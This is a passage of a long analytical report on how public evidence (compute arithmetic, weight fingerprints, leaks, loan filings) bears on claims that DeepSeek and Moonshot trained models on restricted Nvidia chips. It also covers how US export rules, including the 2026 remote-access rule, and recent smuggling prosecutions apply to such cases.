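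The arithmetic is more useful for testing a specific claim. If Moonshot declared that it trained K3 on 1,000 H200s in 75 days, then to process 41 trillion tokens each chip would have had to average about 3.9 quadrillion operations a second, roughly twice its 8-bit rating. Moonshot would then have to show that it had used far less text, run the chips for longer, or started from existing weights. A declaration of 10,000 H200s would pass this test, and the investigator would need purchase records or an inspection to find out whether those chips existed.

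This method is better suited to a limit on the size of training runs, because the total C depends only on the number of active weights and the amount of text. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that extra duties apply to developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. K3 would reach that figure after about 16 trillion tokens, only slightly more than DeepSeek declared for V3. An outsider could therefore make a strong case that K3 exceeds the threshold without knowing which chips Moonshot used, how many it had, or how long they ran.

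## Intelligence, leaks and purchase records: DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3

Neither a fingerprint in the weights nor an estimate of the computing used can show where the chips were, who ran them or how they got there. Journalists and American officials have made claims about these points, relying on informants, government information and a bank's filings. Most of these claims came before DePue published his study in November 2026. Leaks are harder to check than calculations on published weights, which anyone can repeat, because readers have to judge sources whose identities they usually don't know.

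### Smuggled servers for DeepSeek's next model

In December 2025 The Information, an American technology news site, reported that DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand smuggled Blackwell chips, citing six unnamed people with knowledge of the matter. They said smugglers sent the servers to data centres in countries allowed to buy them, then took them apart and brought the pieces into China. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) adds that the installed chips passed an inspection by server companies before the smugglers dismantled the servers.

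If this is right, the sales papers would name a lawful buyer and destination. An inspector who came at the right time would have found the chips there, but the inspection would have shown only where they were that day.

Readers don't know the six people's jobs, so they can't judge how much each could have known. Someone who took servers apart could describe the route but might not know what DeepSeek ran on them, while a DeepSeek engineer might know what ran on them but not the route. Six informants are also stronger evidence than one only if they learned what they know separately. If they are reliable, though, their account covers more links than any other public evidence about DeepSeek. It gives the chip type, the place, the user and the use in developing a model. The dismantling also suggests that the people moving the servers knew they had to hide them, although it doesn't show what DeepSeek's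 managers knew.

The number of chips is less certain. Kasanmascheff gives The Information's figure as about 2,000, but The Information's December article says several thousand. DePue's central estimate for V4-Pro is 3,000 chips, and the same run would take 50% longer with 2,000.

Nvidia called the allegations unsubstantiated and "far-fetched" and promised to look into any credible tip (Alleyne, 2025, *Nvidia Denies ‘Far-Fetched’ Claims as Chip-Smuggling Allegations Target China’s DeepSeek*). A smuggler who takes apart a properly sold server leaves no sign of it in Nvidia's sales records. The reply is evidence that Nvidia had seen no proof of the scheme, but it doesn't show that the scheme didn't exist.

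### The official's account of Inner Mongolia

On 23 February 2026, an unnamed senior Trump administration official said that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Nvidia Blackwell chips (Reuters, *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). The official said the chips were probably at DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia, in northern China. Reuters expected DeepSeek to release the model as early as the following week. V4, which DeepSeek released in April, best fits the description.

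The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek got the chips. Governments can learn things that reporters can't, for example from intercepted messages or confidential company reports. The official stated as fact that the chips were used in training but gave their location only as likely, so the government may have inferred the location from other evidence. The interview is evidence of the type of chip, its use in training, who used it and, more weakly, where. It does not cover when the run took place or who sold the chips.

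The interview confirmed The Information's report, as Reuters said it did, only if the government had its own evidence. The official spoke about ten weeks after the report, and if the government had learned of the chips from The Information's sources, the interview added little beyond the location.

The official also said that the United States expected DeepSeek to remove technical indicators that might reveal its use of American chips. This prediction made the accusation harder to test, because if outsiders had found no trace of Blackwell in V4, the official could have replied that DeepSeek had removed it. But DeepSeek published V4-Flash with hundreds of rows of starting values that a physical B300 reproduced bit for bit. Perhaps DeepSeek never tried to remove anything, or overlooked these rows. The official may also have had other indicators in mind, such as references to Nvidia's software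 in published code.

The interview came while officials in Washington were arguing about whether to let Nvidia sell H200s to China. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official under President Biden, told Reuters that the news showed why exporting any AI chips to China was dangerous. Saif Khan, another former Biden official, said it showed that approving H200 sales would be a lifeline for Chinese companies. The official interviewed may still have been right, but chose what to disclose, and did so when it helped one side of the argument.

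Nvidia declined to comment this time, and DeepSeek did not respond. The Chinese embassy in Washington objected to the "expansive use of export controls" and to politicising trade, but did not say whether DeepSeek had Blackwells.

### Kratsios on Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026. Five days later Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused the company on X of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and using GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", according to AsiaOne's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*. He also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model.

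Kratsios made the claim under his own name and office, so he was easier to hold to it than the official who spoke about DeepSeek. He stated as fact that Moonshot had acquired GB300 servers and had accessed others in Thailand, but said only that it had "likely" used them for training. His phrase "its AI models" doesn't single out K3. Press accounts of the post mention no data centre, operator or date, and no location for the servers that Moonshot acquired.

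It also matters whether Moonshot acquired the chips or only accessed them. Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* notes that a Chinese company could not legally buy Blackwells but could apparently rent them abroad at the time. The Thailand claim, the only one with a location, may therefore describe something lawful. Kratsios's claim about acquired servers would be more serious.

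Moonshot had not publicly responded by the next day (Hamit, 2026, *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*). Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy, called the comments "entirely unfounded" and said China respected intellectual property, according to AsiaOne. China's foreign ministry said it had always opposed turning trade and technology into political weapons. These replies were mostly about the alleged copying and did not specifically address the servers.

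In the same week, a spokesperson for the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, told The Information that the bureau was formally investigating whether Chinese firms like Moonshot were getting access to advanced American chips. An administration official described talks about adding Moonshot to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, as preliminary. Kratsios had announced a conclusion about Moonshot's chips while the responsible agency was still investigating. He may have known more than its investigators, or he may have needed less proof to make a public accusation than they would need to act.

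### Rival accounts of K3's training

Two press accounts of K3's hardware came out at around the same time, and they disagree with Kratsios and with each other. The Information, citing people with knowledge of the matter, reported that Moonshot had used Blackwells in the data centres of two Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware. Neither company had enough of the chips, so Moonshot had to work out how to link eight-chip servers across data centres.

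The Next Web cites a Bloomberg report that Moonshot had trained K3 on 20,000 Nvidia chips supplied by Alibaba, one of its largest investors. Several sources said the chips were H200s, from the Hopper generation. Alibaba denied providing H200s but did not deny the 20,000-chip arrangement, and would not say which chips it had supplied. A person familiar with Moonshot also confirmed that the company had a way to access Blackwells through South-East Asia, but did not say whether it bought or rented them.

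K3's starting values match the 152-SM layout, which gives a way to compare the three accounts:

| Account | Chips | Place | Fit with K3's starting values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kratsios | GB300 servers | Thailand for some, unstated for others | Good, since the GB300 has 152 SMs |
| The Information, as Tom's Hardware relays it | Eight-chip Blackwell servers | Data centres of two Chinese companies | Poor, since such servers normally hold B200s or B300s, with 148 SMs |
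| Bloomberg, as The Next Web relays it | 20,000 Hopper chips, reportedly H200s | Alibaba's cloud, physical location unclear | None, since Hopper chips have 132 SMs |

The fingerprint supports Kratsios's account of the chips, but it comes only from initialisation. Moonshot could have created the starting weights on GB300s and done most of the training on Alibaba's chips. The size of the run doesn't rule out the Alibaba account, because 20,000 Hopper chips could have trained K3 in about 37 days at the speed ratio in Nvidia's own benchmark. All three accounts could be partly true, because a developer may use separate clusters for experiments, pre-training and fine-tuning.

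### The lease in Qingyang

The most detailed purchase record came out on 10 November 2026, when Bloomberg reported on financing documents that named Moonshot as a customer. According to *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026), the documents describe an August deal to rent 32 Super Micro servers with B300 chips in Qingyang, a computing hub in western China. The price was 432 million yuan ($64.8 million), or about $2 million per server, which Bloomberg estimated to be roughly four and a half times the going American rate.

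The servers belonged to Lingmeixin, a Beijing company whose website describes it as a distributor of DJI drones. It had bought them from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks, with the help of a 200 million yuan loan from Beijing Zhongguancun Bank. The servers and the contract with Moonshot were the collateral for the loan. The documents don't show how the drinks company got the servers, and Bloomberg could not confirm whether anyone had an American export licence for them.

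UDN's *高度依賴美國 彭博：月之暗面在大陸租用輝達頂級AI晶片*, an article on a Taiwanese news site, traces the record to a database run by the central bank's credit unit, where Chinese companies must submit details of their loan agreements. Lingmeixin and the bank signed two loan agreements on 4 August, and the bank filed them two days later. The filing is more credible than a leak from someone who wanted the story out, because neither party was writing for journalists or American officials.

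However, Lingmeixin had a reason to exaggerate, because a little-known company can borrow more easily if it has a contract with a famous tenant. The bank had a reason to want the truth, since the contract was part of its security, but it may not have checked with Moonshot. After Bloomberg asked Moonshot, Lingmeixin and the bank for comment on 3 November, the database entry stopped mentioning Moonshot. The change may have been a correction or an attempt to hide a real contract.

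Moonshot denied any business relationship with Lingmeixin and said that it had neither joined nor approved the financing. In UDN's Chinese version of the statement, the company says that it "currently" has no commercial relationship with Lingmeixin, which would not rule out an earlier one. Moonshot's denial is firmer about the loan, which it says it knew nothing about. Nvidia and Super Micro both said that they do no business with the companies involved. Both statements are compatible with the documents, because the servers had already passed through at least one other owner.

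If the documents are accurate, they give a chip type, a city, a month and a user, which no other public evidence about Moonshot does. But they can't explain K3, which Moonshot released in July. The B300 has the wrong number of SMs, and 32 servers would normally hold 256 chips, about 6 per cent of DePue's estimate for that run. The lease also can't explain the B200 or B300 layout in part of Kimi K2.7-Code, which came out before K3. Moonshot must have got the chips for that layout elsewhere, or taken the weights from someone who had such chips. It could have used the Qingyang servers for a later model or to answer users' questions.

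Other evidence makes it less surprising that such chips are in China. Stan cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that hundreds of thousands of restricted chips have been smuggled into the country. The Vanguard mentions B300s found exposed on China Telecom's network, but neither source links a chip to Moonshot.

The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026) reports, citing two people with direct knowledge of the deal, that Moonshot also contracted to rent B300s in an Indonesian data centre. Moonshot agreed to pay about half of the $150 million in advance, when 15 per cent is typical, and the cluster was to open as early as 2027. It dropped the deal in November, after the United States moved to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. This suggests that Moonshot took account of the new rule, though the data centre's owner may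 have been unable to promise a licence.

### How far the fingerprints support the accusations

The officials could not have learned about the chips by examining the published models. One spoke to Reuters about two months before DeepSeek released V4, and Kratsios's post came five days before 27 July, when Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights. DePue's results are therefore a separate check on the officials' claims about chip type.

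A source who turns out to be right about something checkable deserves more trust about the rest. How much more depends on how easily someone without inside knowledge could have guessed the same thing. Suppose a reader gave even odds that the February official was well informed. A well-informed official would be right about the chip type 95 per cent of the time, say, and one repeating rumours 60 per cent of the time, since The Information had already pointed to Blackwell. After DePue's finding, the probability that the official was well informed is

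0.5 × 0.95 ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60) ≈ 0.61

This is only a small rise from 0.5. Kratsios's claim was more specific, because the GB300 implies the 152-SM layout. If an uninformed speaker had one chance in three of naming a chip with the right layout, the same calculation gives 0.74. The inputs are illustrative, but a match supports a precise claim more than a vague one.

A well-informed source can still be wrong about other details. Starting values don't depend on a chip's location or owner, so the study doesn't directly support the claims about the smuggling route, the Inner Mongolian data centre or the Thai servers. It also doesn't confirm Kratsios's claim about the exact chip, because the GB200 and GB300 share a layout.

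### Why officials withhold their evidence

Governments hide how they learn such things because a source often stops working once the target knows about it. If officials quote an intercepted message, the people who sent it will change how they communicate. If they describe a delivery that only a few people saw, the company can work out who talked, and the informant may lose a job or go to prison. An ally or a company may also have shared information on condition that it stayed private. The lease shows how quickly a source can disappear. Bloomberg asked for comment on 3 November, and by the time it published a week later, Moonshot's name had gone from the database.

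Secrecy makes it hard to persuade anyone who doesn't already trust the accuser. Thailand's government would need the name of a data centre to inspect one. A court would need a document or a witness that the defence could challenge. Researchers need evidence they can test, and without it they judge the accusation by whatever they can check themselves.

Kratsios had this problem with his claim about distillation. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) notes that he presented no evidence that K3 had incorporated Fable's outputs. CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* adds that he gave no details of how the government had found out. According to Hamit, some experts doubted that Fable could have been the main source of K3's abilities because the two releases were so close together. *AI experts blast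 US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that other researchers complained about the lack of evidence. The claim about GB300s was in the same post and came with no more evidence, so people who doubted the part about Fable had little reason to believe the part about chips until DePue's study four months later.

A government can sometimes support an accusation by releasing a test instead of revealing a source. The day before Kratsios's post, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American authorities were finding watermarks of US models in many Chinese ones, as The Straits Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI* reports. A watermark is a hidden pattern that a developer builds into a model's outputs. If the authorities published their detection method, anyone could test a Chinese model without the government exposing an informant.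 But Chinese developers could also use the method to filter marked text out of their next training set, so the government would probably have to sacrifice the test's future use to prove its case.

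## What the law makes a breach

If Moonshot only rented the servers in Thailand that Kratsios described in July 2026, probably no one broke an American rule. From late November, a data centre starting a similar rental would have needed a licence from the US government. The chips and the traces they leave in a model would be the same in both cases.

### Licences for moving chips

The main American rules are the Export Administration Regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. They mostly regulate movements of goods, software and technical information. A company may need a licence to export a chip from the United States, to re-export it from one foreign country to another, or to transfer it within a foreign country to a new user or use. Training a model is not one of these acts, so an accuser who can prove that a Chinese company trained on Blackwell chips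 must still find the export, re-export or transfer that gave the company access to them, and show that it needed a licence and had none.

The rules still apply to an item after it leaves the United States, so an American chip remains subject to them even after several foreign owners have resold it. Under the foreign direct product rule, they also cover some goods that were never in the United States, if the manufacturer relied on American technology, software or equipment. For example, BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) reports that the German company Bosch agreed in June 2026 to pay a $36 million penalty for sending about $72 million worth of foreign-made sensors and car software to Huawei from outside the United States without a licence. The rule matters for AI because factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's advanced chips. It applies worldwide for AI chips, and National Law Review (2026)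 notes that a foreign-made chip remains subject to it inside a foreign-made server.

BIS gives each type of item an export control classification number, or ECCN. The number for the most powerful AI chips is 3A090.a, which covers any chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800, as well as some less powerful chips that pack their computing into a small area. The formula is

TPP = 2 × M × b

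where M is the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second, and b is the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 can do about 495 trillion such steps a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, more than three times the limit.

Exporters have needed a licence to send such chips to China since October 2022. In 2023 BIS extended the requirement to companies with headquarters in China, wherever they operate. Some companies thought BIS had dropped this extension in 2025, but on 31 May 2026 it confirmed that the requirement still covered Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5* (2026). In January 2026 BIS eased its policy for the H200 and similar chips, and it now considers applications to sell them to China case by case. The Chinese buyer must screen its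 customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. The change did not cover Blackwell chips, which are far more powerful.

### The gap for rented chips

In a letter to a company that had asked about cloud computing, BIS (2009) wrote that renting out computing capacity was not subject to the export rules because the provider ships nothing to the user. The provider didn't have to ask about its customers' nationality either. The letter made an exception for Americans who know that their service will directly assist work on missiles or on chemical or biological weapons. According to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS reaffirmed this view in 2014.

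Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could therefore apparently rent them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, partly because data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and model weights

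In its last days, the Biden administration tried to regulate finished models as well as chips. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, created a classification, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That is ten times the threshold in the European Union's AI Act. Anyone sending such weights abroad would have needed a licence or an exception. BIS was particularly worried about theft, because a thief can copy weights and instantly send them anywhere in the world.

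The rule also extended the foreign direct product idea to model weights, in section 734.9(l) of the regulations. Weights that a foreign company produced abroad could be subject to American law if it had used controlled chips to train them. For example, a Chinese company that had trained a large model on Blackwells in Malaysia and kept the weights private might have needed an American licence to copy its own model to Beijing.

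BIS exempted open-weight models, in line with its usual practice for published technology. To prove a breach, an accuser would have had to show that:

- the developer had not published the weights
- training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations
- controlled chips had done the training
- somebody had sent the weights to another country without a licence or an exception

DePue's fingerprint could hardly have helped with this, because it can be read only from a model's weights, and the rule exempted models with public weights. For a closed model, an investigator would have needed a leaked or seized copy of the weights, since the model's answers are evidence only of the chips that serve it. The accuser would probably have had to rely on the developer's records or on someone who had seen them.

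DePue's estimate for Kimi K3 implies about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly a quarter of the 10²⁶ limit, so K3 would have been exempt even if Moonshot had kept its weights private. Reaching the limit in 90 days would take about 14,700 GB200 chips at 35 per cent utilisation.

The same rule would have restricted the renting of chips. Companies in 18 friendly countries could have imported advanced chips under an exception if they first certified how they would use them. They would have needed permission from BIS to rent enough computing to train a model covered by ECCN 4E091 to a company from outside the group. A data centre in Japan would have breached its certification if it had rented that much computing to a Chinese company without permission. To prove the breach, an investigator would have needed to know how much capacity the customer had and where it was headquartered, but not what it had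 trained.

Companies were due to start complying with most of the rule on 15 May 2025. Shortly before that date, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not remove it from the regulations. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) warned in February 2026 that the current or a later administration could still enforce it. BIS formally rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that both ECCN 4E091 and section 734.9(l) were removed with it. The Commerce Department can still restrict a particular model by letter, as it did with Claude Fable 5.

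### The guidance of May 2025

When BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, it also published guidance on how older rules applied to AI, including to training for Chinese customers. A supplier might need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign cloud company if it knew both that the company would use them to train a model for a customer headquartered in China and that the model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The same could apply to chips already installed abroad and to Americans who helped with the training.

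The guidance came closer to regulating training than the chip rules did, but an accuser also had to know the model's purpose. Weights don't reveal who will use a model or for what, and most Chinese developers sell general-purpose models to the public. The guidance was more useful for telling suppliers which customers to examine. According to *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, it pointed them to data centres above 10 megawatts.

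Another document dealt with Huawei's Ascend chips. General Prohibition 10 bars anyone from buying, selling, servicing or using an item if they know that an export violation has occurred in connection with it. BIS considered it likely that Huawei's chips depended on American technology and that nobody had obtained the necessary licence. BIS first announced that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world was a violation, but soon changed the wording to a warning that using them risked a violation.

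General Prohibition 10 is unusual because it can make using a chip a breach in itself. For a model such as Pangu, an accuser wouldn't need forensic evidence of the chip type, because Huawei advertised that it had trained the model on Ascend. The prohibition also covers other companies' chips. If DeepSeek knew that smugglers had brought its Blackwells into China, training on them could be a violation, even if someone else arranged the smuggling.

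### The data-centre rule of November 2026

BIS's interim rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) covers much of the gap for rented chips. It was released on 16 November 2026, took effect on 19 November, and adds section 744.24 to the regulations. A company now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre in any foreign country if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP. The rule counts a company as Chinese if the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. It treats companies from Macau and from other countries under an American arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran, the same way.

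The rule adds up the TPP of all the chips that such customers can use. An H100 or H200 counts for 15,832, so 758 of them exceed the limit. For newer chips, 334 B200s, 223 B300s or five racks of GB200s are enough. Two or more data centres count together if a network lets them share work as one facility. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the count as covering all the access that restricted companies receive at a facility. On that reading, three unrelated Chinese tenants with 300 H100s each would together exceed the limit.

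Some clusters from the cases above show how low this is. The table treats each one as if a data centre outside China had rented it out:

| Cluster | Chips | Total TPP | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, as declared | 2,048 H800s | 32.4 million | 270% |
| The servers in the Qingyang lease | 256 B300s | 13.8 million | 115% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DePue's lowest estimate | 250 B200s | 9.0 million | 75% |
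| The same number of newer chips | 250 B300s | 13.5 million | 113% |
| Kimi K3, DePue's estimate | 4,500 GB200s | 162 million | 1,350% |

The fingerprint in the V4-Flash rows is the same for B200s and B300s, so it can't always settle whether a licence was needed. A data centre with between 223 and 333 chips would need one for B300s but not for B200s.

The limit applies to capacity, however long the customer uses it. A tenant with 333 B200s is just under the limit, and at 35 per cent utilisation it could repeat the computing that went into DeepSeek-V3 in a little under five months. A cluster of that size needs less than a megawatt, so it would be hard for an outside observer to notice in a large data centre's electricity use.

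The licence requirement does not cover computing that customers use only for systems that rank or recommend products and content, if the supplier reports it to BIS. It also doesn't cover data centres in the United States, as *BIS Buys a New Toaster* points out, because nobody has exported the chips inside them. But American ownership does not exempt a data centre in Malaysia.

The same rule introduces a separate licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer intends to do with them. Recipients with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports.

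### What counts as knowing

Under export law, a supplier can know something without being certain of it. The regulations, as quoted in BIS's 2009 letter, define knowledge of a circumstance to include "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". They set no numerical threshold for a high probability. A supplier that suspects a Chinese company is behind its customer can't protect itself by deciding not to ask.

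Section 744.24 also requires a chip supplier to obtain information about how the data centre checks its own customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre won't or can't provide enough information, that is a red flag, and the law presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

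This makes knowledge easier to prove. Suppose a server company sells 2,000 B200s to a data centre in Kuala Lumpur and asks who will use them. If the data centre refuses to answer and the company ships anyway, the unanswered question and the shipping record would usually be enough to establish knowledge. The accuser doesn't need a message in which an employee mentions a Chinese tenant.

The questions may also have to go beyond the data centre's direct customers. Holland & Knight reports that the rule applies when a non-Chinese customer trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. For example, the supplier would need a licence if it had reason to know that a Chinese developer was paying a research firm in Singapore to rent the chips and run the training.

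The law judges suppliers on what they knew at the time of the transaction, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. An honest sale therefore remains lawful even if the data centre takes on a large Chinese tenant two years later. But BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, and whoever makes it, normally the data centre's owner or operator, must get a licence. Suppliers that ship chips without a licence must warn the recipient of this requirement, which makes it difficult for an operator to claim later that it didn't know the rule.

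BIS can also notify a company by letter that it needs a licence for certain items or customers. After that, the company can no longer claim it had no warning of the risk.

### Data centres that already had Chinese tenants

A data centre that was already supplying more than the limit to Chinese companies before 19 November 2026 has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if it wants to continue. BIS has announced future export restrictions as the consequence of missing the deadline, so the data centre could lose access to new American chips. WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't specify which existing prohibition the operator would breach by continuing without a licence. The risk to the operator's future supplies is therefore clearer than whether it would be breaking the law by continuing after the deadline.

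A continuing rental may also be lawful because the operator has a licence, since BIS says it will decide each application case by case. BIS doesn't normally publish individual licences, so an outsider who sees a Chinese company using Blackwell chips in Malaysia in March 2027 may not know whether the data centre's operator has one.

WilmerHale also doubts whether BIS had the authority to make the rule. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it power over remote use of chips. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it has not become law. A data centre that BIS accuses of a breach could argue that Congress allowed BIS to regulate movements of chips but not the sale of computing time. BIS's strongest answer would be that section 744.24 formally regulates the supply and transfer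 of chips, and that the rental only determines which transfers need a licence. That answer is stronger for sales of new chips than for chips that have been in the same rack for two years.

### Whether earlier rentals were lawful

In its explanation of the new rule, BIS claimed that some rentals had been unlawful since 2023. The 2023 control applies to chips exported or transferred "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS writes that this phrase had always covered both the company that receives the chips and a Chinese company that bought them through others or remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing. BIS invited companies that had broken the 2023 control to report themselves.

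*BIS Buys a New Toaster* treats the claim as a retroactive ban, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier data centres contestable. The 2009 letter is awkward for BIS because BIS had said for years that providing computing capacity was outside the rules. But in that letter BIS was answering a question about the service itself, not about shipping chips abroad on a Chinese company's behalf. BIS's position is therefore reasonable where a Chinese company arranged and paid for the chip purchase. It is much weaker where a data centre bought chips for its general business and later found that one customer used most of them.

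The two tests can give opposite results for the same customer. A Chinese company that rents all 300 B200s in a small data centre uses only 10.8 million TPP, so only the 2023 control would apply. A company that rents 4,000 of 10,000 B200s uses 40 per cent of the capacity but 144 million TPP, twelve times the new limit.

### One training run in two different years

Suppose a company in Beijing rents those 4,000 B200s from a Malaysian data centre in spring 2026, trains a model on them for 75 days and publishes the weights. At 35 per cent utilisation, the run takes about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The data centre belongs to a Malaysian firm that bought all 10,000 chips in late 2025 for its general cloud business.

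The AI Diffusion Rule was still in the regulations that spring. Its control on weights would not have covered the model, because the training run was only a fifth of the limit and the company published the model. Its control on chips would have restricted the purchase, because Malaysia was not among the 18 friendly countries. A buyer there could receive only 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, equal to 747 B200s, and the firm would have needed a licence or special approval for the other 9,000 or so chips. But BIS had already announced that it would not enforce the rule, and no other rule required a licence to sell Blackwells to a Malaysian company, so the data centre's purchase was lawful in practice.

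The customer's 40 per cent share is too small to trigger the 2023 control as BIS now reads it. The accuser would instead have to show that the Beijing company was the real buyer, for example with evidence that it paid for the chips in advance through the Malaysian firm. Without such evidence, the spring 2026 run breached no rule that BIS was enforcing.

If the same data centre signed its first contract with the Beijing company in March 2027, with everything else unchanged, section 744.24 would apply because the new use counts as a transfer. The Malaysian firm would need a licence even though it bought the chips lawfully and they haven't moved. It couldn't use the 90-day period, because it had no large Chinese customer before the rule took effect.

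The accuser would have to show the following about each run:

| Link | Spring 2026 | Spring 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip type | A controlled chip | A controlled chip, in numbers that exceed 12 million TPP |
| Use in training | Not required | Not required, but the computing must not be only for recommender systems |
| Place | Malaysia, since in China the chips would have needed a licence anyway | Any data centre outside the United States |
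| Time | The supply of the chips came after the 2023 control took effect | The new use, or the supply of new chips, began on or after 19 November 2026 |
| User | A company with Chinese headquarters that bought the chips through others or used over half the computing | A company with Chinese headquarters, directly or through an intermediary |
| Rule in force | The 2023 control, on a reading that BIS set out in November 2026 | Section 744.24, with no licence in place |
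| Knowledge | Whoever supplied the chips knew that they were for the Chinese company | The operator knew who its customer was, or was aware of a high probability |

The accuser doesn't need to prove training in either year, because the law would treat a rental of this size the same way if the customer used the chips to answer users' questions. Evidence from a model's weights can support the claim that a company had access to the chips, but whether it broke the law depends on how much access it had, when that access began and who provided it.

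The main duty in 2027 also falls on the Malaysian operator, not the developer in Beijing. The developer could be liable for causing or helping with the operator's breach, but proving that would require evidence about the developer's own conduct. The published model would be a lead in a case against the operator, where the best evidence would be the operator's contracts, customer checks and correspondence with its supplier.

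### A fingerprint without a date

The models from both runs could have the same 148-SM layout, so the layout would not show which run took place under the new rule. Release dates help only a little. Suppose the Beijing company publishes a model in April 2027, and its starting values match a B200 or B300. The company might have trained the model on a new rental that began in January, which would have needed a licence. It might also have completed the run in October 2026, before the rule existed, and then spent months testing the model. Or it might have initialised the model in 2026 and done most of the training later on permitted chips.

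The model's knowledge can help narrow down when it was trained. If it can describe events from February 2027 without looking them up, its developer must have trained it on some text written after they happened. But that training could have been a short final stage, run on other chips and starting from older weights.

The date of a training run matters much less if an investigator can prove that the chips were in China. Suppliers have needed a licence to send Blackwell chips there since Nvidia began making them, so a run in a Chinese data centre in either 2026 or 2027 points to an unlawful transfer unless someone had a licence. For a run in Malaysia, the same fingerprint could come from a lawful or an unlawful rental, so the investigator has to establish the date more precisely.

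Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use (The Vanguard USA, 2026). An import record would show when the chips arrived, and a sharp rise in power use could show when a large run began. Investigators would still need the rental contract to link that rise to a particular customer.

A published fingerprint could also affect what suppliers know about later sales. Before DePue's study, a server company might have had no reason to connect a data centre's tenant with Blackwell chips. If the tenant is now on the list of developers whose models match those chips, the supplier would find it harder to argue that it was unaware of a high probability of a breach.

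## What prosecutors have proved

American prosecutors have secured guilty pleas for breaking chip export rules without examining any AI model. Their evidence came from shipping papers, product labels and bank transfers, which can show where chips went, when they moved and who sent them.

### Operation Gatekeeper

On 8 December 2025 the US Justice Department announced the results of an investigation called Operation Gatekeeper. Alan Hao Hsu, a businessman from the Houston area, and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty two months earlier to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others knowingly exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. They falsified the shipping papers to hide what the chips were and where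 they were going. Hsu and Hao Global received more than $50 million in wire transfers that originated in China.

Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China* reports on one shipment. On 12 November 2024 Hsu travelled to North Carolina to inspect the chips, then sent paperwork that described them as "Computer Servers". The chips left for Singapore on 25 November and went on to Hong Kong without the required licence. Because Hsu had inspected the chips, the false description is good evidence that he meant to hide them.

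Prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong, who owns a technology company in New York, and Benlin Yuan, who runs the American subsidiary of a large Chinese IT company. Gong's associates allegedly bought chips through front buyers, who claimed the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries where exports needed no licence. Workers in American warehouses then allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with the name of a fake company, SANDKYAN. CyberScoop reports from court documents that an undercover agent saw the relabelling. Yuan allegedly agreed to tell inspectors not to mention China, and discussed giving the authorities false information about the customer.

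The Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2025) against Gong is based on a Commerce Department agent's affidavit and lists two offences, conspiracy and smuggling goods from the United States. Yuan is charged with conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law behind the chip rules. The Wire China reported in March 2026 that both men had pleaded not guilty and faced a jury trial in Houston, so the accounts of their conduct are still allegations. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, with sentencing scheduled for 18 February 2026.

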